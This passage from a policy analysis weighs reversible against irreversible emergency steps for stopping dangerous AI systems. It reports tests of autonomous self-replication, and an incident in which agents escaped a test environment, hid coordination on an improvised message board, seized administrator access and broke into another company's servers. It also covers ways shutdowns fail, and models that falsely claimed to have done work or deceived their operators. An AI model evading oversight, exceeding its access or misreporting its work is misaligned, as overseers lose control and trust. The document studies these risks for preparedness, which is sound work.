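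Permanence also benefits honest users. They can run an open model on private data without sending the data to another company, and they can rely on the model because nobody can change it or take it away. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An order that stopped the release of such a model would have kept it from defenders as well as attackers.

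Some governments can still try to withdraw a model after release. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and may fine a provider that doesn't comply. The provider can then stop distributing the weights and end its own hosted service. Websites that host models would probably remove their copies, and far fewer people would come across the model by accident. Law-abiding businesses would also have a reason to stop using it.

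None of this stops somebody who already has the file and intends to keep it. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each has a 99.9 percent chance of obeying a recall, about ten copies would remain on average, and the chance that none remained would be less than one in 20,000. One remaining copy is enough for somebody to publish the model again. A recall can therefore reduce how widely people use a model, which may prevent much of the harm from careless or opportunistic users, but it does little to stop a determined one.

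Officials have a better chance before the release, when they can still delay publication and reverse that decision later. They often know the date. AISI, for example, knew in advance that Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026. But someone has to examine the model in that time, and The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary review of powerful models did not yet cover open ones. A developer in another country could also ignore an order to wait.

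### Autonomous spread in tests

Thieves and developers are people whom a government can try to find and pressure. Autonomous spread is harder to assess because the AI system itself would have to obtain computers, run on them and avoid removal. Most evidence on whether it can do so comes from tests.

AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 groups of tests that cover obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing, running on a new machine and keeping access to it. The best of the seven models AISI tried had a better than even chance of passing in 15 of the groups. That measure is generous, because a model usually passes if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with only a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would then have a slightly better than even chance of passing.

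Some of the models' failures would matter a great deal outside a laboratory. All seven failed a simulated identity check of the kind a financial company might use, and they struggled to maintain a lasting presence on other machines. But some models refused a task after noticing that the setting was artificial, or claimed to have done work they hadn't attempted, so the scores may understate their abilities. AISI treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't spread by itself, while one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

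AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 groups of tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. It still judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests were simplified and a real system would have to complete many steps in a row without anybody noticing.

Having to complete many stages sharply reduces a system's chance of success. If a system had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. But a system that could try ten times would succeed at least once about 75 percent of the time, so a low success rate is reassuring only if an early failure would alert the defenders.

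*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested a longer sequence, in which a model had to break into another machine and leave a working AI model running there. The share of runs that ended with a copy able to answer was:

| Model | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 percent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 percent |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0 percent |

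Claude Opus 4.5 made 43 attempts. It took control of the target machine in 37 of them, obtained the weights in 32 and started a copy in 26, but only six copies answered. GPT-5.4's success rate rises to 33 percent without the runs in which it refused. Refusals therefore prevented more than half of its possible successes, and someone who had the weights could remove that protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of these models on computers they control, so the models were presumably copying some other model, not themselves. A single answer also doesn't show that a copy could pay for its own computing or stay hidden for a month. But developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so these rates probably understate what the best systems can do now.

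### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in happened on real computers, though it was not a planned test of spreading. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that after escaping their test environment, OpenAI's models chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold clues to passing the test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

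Running code on a server is much easier for an agent than installing a copy of the model there. An agent can send commands to a distant machine while its weights remain with the developer, who can end the agent's activity by stopping inference. The developer would lose that option if the agent installed its weights elsewhere, which requires a machine with enough suitable chips.

The incident therefore shows that AI agents can get through the defences of a real company, which AISI's tests in 2025 could not establish. It isn't evidence that they can keep a copy of themselves running afterwards.

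If a copy did escape, people might still regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Officials can plan a response to the first kind but can only try to prevent the second. Tkeshelashvili and two colleagues make a similar distinction in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). At their highest warning level, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large in scale.

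Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a system from removing it. Officials might stop a system by disconnecting its computers, then find that dormant copies restart when they restore the connection. Disruption that looks temporary could then last as long as officials have to keep the restrictions in place.

### Conficker

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, show how long autonomous spread can last. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a fix the month before. Estimates of the number of infected computers at its peak range from a few million to more than ten million.

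Security companies, researchers and internet authorities formed a working group that blocked most of the worm's channels for receiving instructions. Its makers eventually abandoned it, but Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group's intervention. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. The paper suggests that some internet providers may have thought the disabled worm was too small a threat to be worth removing.

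If the peak was ten million machines, the number fell by about nine-tenths in six years. At that rate, the last infected machine would disappear about 42 years after the peak. This is only an illustration, since old computers break and their owners replace them, but it shows how much longer it can take to remove every copy than to remove most of them.

Conficker also did much less damage than people feared. In 2009 it installed software that sent junk email and tried to sell fake security programs, and it disrupted some hospitals and armed forces. After its makers lost control of it, the copies proved nearly permanent but did little, so most of the harm was temporary.

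An AI system could be easier to remove than Conficker in one way and harder in another. Conficker was a small program that could run unnoticed on an office computer. A leading AI model needs expensive chips that use a lot of electricity, and their owner is likely to notice someone else using them. This advantage may not last, because Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware perform as well as the best models did a year or less earlier. Conficker also could not adapt once its makers had gone, whereas a capable AI system might look for new computers and change its methods when defenders blocked the old ones. No past worm shows how long such a system would survive.

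### How the three cases compare

| Case | What is permanent | After how long | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The copy, once it is on a machine nobody can trace. The thief's lead is usually temporary | Hours for the copy. The lead lasts perhaps 4 to 8 months, and longer for an unreleased model or an unusual skill | High for the copy, moderate for the lead, low for how much harm a thief would do |
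| Open release | The copies and the developer's loss of control over them. A recall can still reduce use | As soon as people who will not delete the model have downloaded it, often within hours | High, though the harm depends on the model |
| Autonomous spread | Possibly the copies and the loss of control, if a system can keep itself running | Unknown. Conficker lasted more than six years on ordinary computers | Low, because the evidence consists of simplified tests, one break-in and a comparison with older software |

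## What reversible steps can and cannot stop

In the comparison of expected losses, an irreversible step was better only when a few copies of the model were on known machines elsewhere, not while the model was still in house or once copies were everywhere. The comparison used invented chances of success. Whether real emergencies follow the same pattern depends on which steps are available, who controls them and how long they take.

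### Levels of intervention

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and Feldgoise and colleagues treat AI kill switches as the same kind of device. But a refinery usually has one operator, while an AI system may depend on equipment and software that belong to several companies. The researchers therefore describe kill switches at different "intervention levels", from the chips and buildings that run the system to the software and networks through which it acts.

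| Level | Narrow step | Broad step | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Refuse one customer, or block one harness (a program that lets a model use tools) | Stop inference for everybody | The developer, or a company running the model |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses | The data centre or internet providers |
| Hardware and buildings | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The data centre's operator or the electricity company |

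Reconnecting the equipment or lifting the block reverses every step in the table, so the reversible-only rule would allow all of them for a short time.

The narrow steps are often enough against a criminal using a company's hosted model. An AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad steps and much more coordination. Before issuing an order, an official needs to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive step that will stop it, who can take that step, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. At 01:00 in the overnight theft, the duty officer knew all of this. At 05:40 she knew where the stolen copy was, but the hosting company was not answering the phone.

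### While the system is still in house

A developer can stop inference on its own machines, withdraw the system's passwords and access keys, and cut its network connections. If staff know which machines to stop, this takes minutes. An official has to deal with only one company.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describe four ways in which these controls could fail:

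- The developer refuses to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act because the system is operating by itself.
- The system has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it.
- People don't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

A capable and hostile system would try to cause all four failures, for instance by deceiving or threatening the people who could switch it off. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against treating a combination of failures as unlikely bad luck.

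None of these failures calls for destroying anything. A developer that refuses to act has to be ordered to, and people who can't agree need better evidence or a rule for when to stop. If the company's controls no longer work, somebody has to go to the machines and turn them off, which is still reversible. Destroying the weights would help only if someone, or the system itself, could turn the machines on again.

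### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

The July 2026 break-in was a real test of these controls. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that the models' weights left its own computers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives dates and often exact times. Times in both the report and the table are in Coordinated Universal Time.

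| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call team advises that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They take the service offline |
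| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | The break-in ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
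| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family, and they lock its weights away |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it |
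| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing who had sent it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Containment took two days after detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. By the time OpenAI made contact on 20 July, Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials.

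OpenAI owned the tests and could have stopped them at any time without asking a court, a regulator or another company. A government order could not have come much sooner than OpenAI's own response. An official who read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would have known that an AI agent had attacked a company, but not which developer to order to stop. Her only choice would have been to order every plausible developer to suspend its agents, and by then the attack had been over for three days.

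Late detection explains more, but OpenAI had already received warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the first Hugging Face server was affected, the on-call team knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. On 5 July staff knew that agents had taken control of the service. They treated this as a security flaw, repaired it and let the tests resume two days later. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that some signals could have led to an earlier response.

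The managers in the overnight theft made a similar mistake. In both cases an alarm went off, and people with the authority to act found an explanation that made stopping seem unnecessary.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Part of this monitoring is software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the alert would have come by early on 10 July. The company's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity would then have applied.

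The claim is plausible, since the agents had been on the internet since 8 July and wrote about their plans in detail. But OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and does not say how many false alarms the same software would have raised in an ordinary month. If the software had sent staff fifty alerts a night, they might have ignored the ones about the agents.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That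 excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and everything OpenAI did after 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike also helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to do so.

### What OpenAI's response shows about stopping a system in house

Although the steps were simple, staff did not begin stopping the tests on 19 July until five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a company store and created an administrator account for themselves.

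A developer can shorten this delay by letting software act before people do. OpenAI is building a tool that can find and halt tests of a given type across the company, and another that ends a test if staff do not answer an alert. For severe problems, according to Axios, it aims for a shutdown procedure that needs no human. Like the 30-minute rule, automatic action suits only steps that are easy to undo.

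Stopping the agents also did not remove the files they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found those files and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service. Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a system and removing it applies even to a company's own network.

To remove the traces, OpenAI had to delete administrator accounts that its models had created, and erase and rebuild the machines it knew they had compromised. It did this safely because it owned the machines and kept the stored data when it took the internal service offline on 5 July. It also kept the models' weights in restricted storage. An owner needs no emergency power to destroy its own property after saving what matters, so a rule about government orders hardly affects an owner who does this.

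On 29 July, six days after OpenAI staff reported that they had shut everything down, they found another version of the model still in use. They had missed it even though OpenAI had full access to its own systems and good reason to search them thoroughly. An official cannot assume that a system is still in house, or has stopped, merely because the developer says so.

### When a few copies are on known machines elsewhere

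Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the electricity when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify and the developer can't shut it down. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model, trains the model further for hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The developer has no control over this version. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and starts demanding money. It sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

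Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses from the most precise to the least. Each one matters when those above it have failed.

| Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and withdraw its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
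| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised. A court order takes time |
| Compel others to disconnect the network | Internet companies, data centre's operator | Officials miss one of many routes, or the law is untested or unsuitable |
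| Cut electricity from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

If the data centre's operator cooperates, a reversible step is enough. A technician turns off the machine, the copy stops running, and every file stays on the disk. The firm can get its machine back if the officials were wrong, and a court can decide what happens to the weights. An immediate wipe would not help the firm's hospital victims any further.

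If the operator refuses to shut the system down, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly, even if the government had already decided to stop the system. They identify five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the computers that run the system, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about which laws and institutions would apply. Sites that could run a model are also smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those that could train one.

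Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. If an electricity company disconnects a site at noon on Monday and the site's generators have fuel for 48 hours, the AI system there can run until noon on Wednesday. That is long enough to send out a one-terabyte model 21 times over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the same power line supplies a clinic without a generator, the clinic loses its electricity at once.

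Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act fits that description, since its orders go to the company that offers the system and not to the owners of buildings, networks or power lines.

There may also be little time. If the intruder in the overnight theft has two copies at 07:40 and each machine keeps sending the file to a new one, there will be 128 copies by about nine in the evening. Officials who need a day to get a court order for one machine would have lost track of the others before it arrived. Few thieves would want that many copies, because each one increases the risk of discovery, but a gang that wanted to publish the model, or an AI system trying to survive, might want far more.

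An irreversible step can therefore matter when a few copies are on known machines, but only if whoever runs the machines is hostile or out of reach, the police are too slow, and somebody can get into the machines remotely. Even then, a remote shutdown may work as well as a wipe unless somebody can turn the machines back on. These conditions held in the invented case at 05:40, but they may be uncommon, because a large system needs expensive chips, and most companies that rent out such chips have staff on duty at night and a reputation to protect.

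The pattern in the invented numbers is roughly right, but "a few known copies" is too broad a category. A copy at a cooperative data centre belongs in the same category as a model still in house, because turning off the machine it runs on stops it.

### When copies are everywhere

Once copies are on many unknown machines, officials don't know which owners to call. The remaining proposals try to affect every computer at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND Corporation paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three of them, chosen because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He assumed that an AI system had spread or was about to spread around the world and threatened human well-being on a large scale.

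Another AI could be used against the dangerous system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the dangerous system needs. Another kind would hunt for the dangerous system and delete it. These tools are highly speculative, but Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than the other options.

An AI system built to hunt down a spreading AI would have one advantage, because it could use whole data centres openly while its opponent had to steal computing power. But to win, it might need as much independence as the system it was hunting, and its makers might then lose control of it too. An off switch would be a weakness that the opponent could exploit. Releasing the hunting system could be as hard to reverse as the spread it was meant to stop.

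Officials could try to shut down the internet by attacking its routing, the system that directs data between networks. That would require controlling nearly all of the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

They could instead attack the domain name system, which translates memorable names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI system could also store the numerical addresses and not need the names.

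Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and many private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic, but it would slow the AI system without removing it. People would then have to find the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

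An internet shutdown, like other broad network measures, is reversible only in the sense that engineers can restore the connections. A legislature that allowed any reversible step, however broad, might unintentionally allow a shutdown.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field about tenfold, and data centres often have similar protection. Vermeer doubts that anyone can know how much damage a pulse would do to data centres without setting one off.

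Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and respond. The pulses would also damage the power grid, which people depend on at least as much as the AI system does, so if the system survived, people would be less able to fight it.

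Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution once such a system has spread globally. His paper is a preliminary look at three options, so it does not rule out better ones. But it does not support the idea that officials are failing to stop a worldwide spread because the law forbids permanent steps. The nuclear pulse is the most clearly irreversible of the three options, and Vermeer thinks it may not be viable.

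Smaller steps still help when copies of the system are everywhere. Software companies can fix the flaws it exploits, and internet companies can block the addresses from which people control it, as the Conficker working group did with some success. These steps are reversible. They don't remove the copies, but they reduce the harm, which is all officials can realistically aim for at that point.

### What preparation would change

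Vermeer excluded any option that required long negotiations during the crisis. He notes that if governments and companies had planned in advance, they would have other options, including quick local and regional responses instead of a single drastic one. Preparation may therefore let reversible steps work when officials would otherwise have to choose between a permanent step and doing nothing.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, found that governments and developers were poorly prepared. They had no agreed list of warning signs and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checking. Somani and colleagues recommend:

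- a shared definition of loss of control
- agreed procedures for raising an alarm, with regular exercises
- better tracking of computing resources
- containment measures that are fast and flexible

OpenAI's experience supports the recommendation about thresholds. After the break-in, the company said it was defining which behaviour requires staff to raise the alarm, and who may pause or end an activity. On 27 June the on-call team had a warning but judged for itself whether to stop the test. The attack would probably not have happened under a rule that stopped agents caught using a forbidden communication channel until somebody had explained why they used it. Such a rule would have delayed the test.

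China starts from a more general emergency system, which its law divides into prevention, warning, response and recovery. The authorities have begun to extend this system to advanced AI, and officials can use lines of command that already exist for floods and epidemics. To find the right machine and turn it off within an hour, they would still need the same practical things as officials elsewhere, such as a current list of data centres and a contact at each one who can be reached by phone.

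Preparation can also replace some irreversible steps with reversible ones. At 05:40 the engineers could wipe the hosting company's disk but had no time to copy the other customer's files off it. They could instead have encrypted the disk, which scrambles its contents, and kept the key. If the disk can process 500 megabytes a second, encrypting a terabyte would take about 33 minutes of the two hours available. The thief could no longer send the model, and the customer could have her records back in the morning. Criminals who hold files for ransom use the same method, so it works without the machine owner's consent. The engineers would need a program tested in advance, since a mistake could destroy the files, and the law would have to allow them to use it.

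Hosting companies could also take regular snapshots of their customers' disks and store them elsewhere. An innocent customer whose machine was wiped would then lose only the changes made since the last snapshot.

Another kind of preparation would make suspensions less disruptive. A post on an online forum, *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, proposes requiring companies that provide AI services to keep a weaker, safer model ready to replace a dangerous one, and compares this to the rule that hospitals must have backup power. If a hospital's booking system could switch to the weaker model within minutes, an official would have less reason to hesitate before suspending the stronger one. The replacement would have to be able to do the work without sharing the flaw that caused the emergency.

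The invented figures used earlier for a few known copies show roughly how much preparation is enough. If the alarm has a 10 percent chance of being true, wiping is better only if the reversible step works less than 40 percent of the time. Preparation that raised the reversible step's chance of success from 20 to 50 percent would remove the case for wiping.

The reversible step has to be much more reliable when the alarm is well founded. If the alarm is 90 percent likely to be true, the step has to work about 84 percent of the time to be the better choice. A list of telephone numbers would not be enough to reach that rate, which would probably require trained staff at the hosting companies, tools that officials had already tested on real machines, and a judge who could issue an order within the hour.

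Some machines would remain out of reach. A thief who owns the computer will not turn it off when asked, and a government that sponsored the theft will not enforce another country's court order. In these cases officials have remote access at most, and the thief can disconnect the machine as soon as he notices them.

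## False alarms and misuse in past emergencies

The comparison of expected losses depends on how often emergency findings prove false and how often officials misuse the power to act on them, and engineers cannot supply either number. The laboratory studies of action and omission bias mostly tested people with nothing at stake, but past emergencies show what officials did with real power. The two most useful questions about each emergency are whether the alarm was right and whether anyone could undo the response.

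### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Only one of these cases involves a leading AI model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking.

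Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way past those safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

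The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national in any country, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

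The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains, but it had never issued one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

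- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

It is doubtful that either ground covers the use of a hosted model like Fable 5. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department had none.

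Lutnick warned that Anthropic's models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not answer the concern about military intelligence users without knowing what the government thought they could do with the model.

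The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a government request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official described hours of pleading before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw exporting Fable 5 as a threat.

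Some officials had been worried since before that Friday. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, cites an official's claim that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order, because the law did not require them to.

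### Whether the June alarm was right

Amazon's researchers did get past the safeguards, but people dispute what an attacker would gain by doing the same. According to Kahn (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, examined the technique and found it easy, since it amounted to asking the model to fix some code. She concluded that Fable 5 was more useful to people defending software than the technique was to attackers.

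Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, which in one case was to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little, since an attacker could use one of the others. Nearly 80 security executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

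Much of this evidence comes from a company that wanted its product back. The government has not published the evaluation Kessler described, so outsiders cannot check it. There may have been a second warning. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that the head of a testing team at Britain's AISI claimed "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak four days before the order. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities, in effect giving the public Mythos 5. The report is third-hand, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. But if officials knew about the claim, they had a stronger reason to act than the Amazon report alone gave them.

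The alarm was probably greatly overstated, judging by the public evidence. Officials with access to secret evaluations may have known something that would change this assessment, and a court might have examined that information if a case had gone far enough.

Three days after the order, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticised it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He accepted that its legal authority was plausible but called it a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts. No published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could act, or what a developer had to do to end the restriction. He wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

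The lack of a standard caused immediate problems. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Other developers, whose models also had jailbreaks, could not tell whether they would be next.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the missing standard. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what tests the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to lift the order. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. His bill would probably not have allowed the June order, because a jailbreak found by outside researchers is not one of the four kinds of incident it covers.

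### What the government could undo after 18 days

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

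The order's most important effect was therefore reversible, because Anthropic still had the weights and restored the service within a day of getting permission. If Lutnick had been able to order the weights deleted on the evening of 12 June, the later tests would have come too late to help.

Legion, a start-up and Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over export curbs on Anthropic's models. It called the harm irreparable, arguing that no company could regain ground lost in such a fast-moving industry, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that Legion dropped the case after the order ended.

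The defence of the reversible-only rule assumes that somebody independent will later examine an order made quickly. But Legion's case never produced a ruling on whether the order was lawful or whether its harm was permanent, because the government and the company ended the order through private negotiation in June.

The order also had effects that outlasted it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the detailed terms are secret and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

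Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had ways to limit a model's distribution if they did not share it with the government first, although sharing was voluntary under an executive order of 2 June. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. These changes may make new models safer, but no legislature voted for them. An official can gain lasting influence over an industry from an order that lasts less than three weeks, and a ban on permanent steps does not prevent this.

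Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

Two courts examined the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and disagreed. A federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Four weeks later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel held that national security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

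Neither ruling was about the Commerce Department's order, and the government lifted that order after 18 days, which counts against the theory that officials wanted to ruin the company. But the judges, who had months to read the evidence, disagreed about whether officials had acted in good faith, so nobody is likely to produce a reliable yearly rate of misuse.

### Denmark's mink

In 2020 Denmark was one of the world's largest producers of mink fur, with more than 1,000 farms. The coronavirus reached the farms that June, and mink passed it back to people. On 3 November the Statens Serum Institut, the country's public health laboratory, advised that continued mink farming was a significant risk to public health. The next day the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that Denmark would kill all its mink, with published totals ranging from about 15 million to 17 million.

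The most alarming evidence concerned a variant called Cluster 5, which had several changes in the part of the virus that antibodies attack. The institute's early laboratory tests, on a small number of blood samples, suggested that antibodies from people who had recovered from Covid-19 worked less well against it. Companies were then running the final trials of the first vaccines, and officials feared that the variant would make the vaccines less effective.

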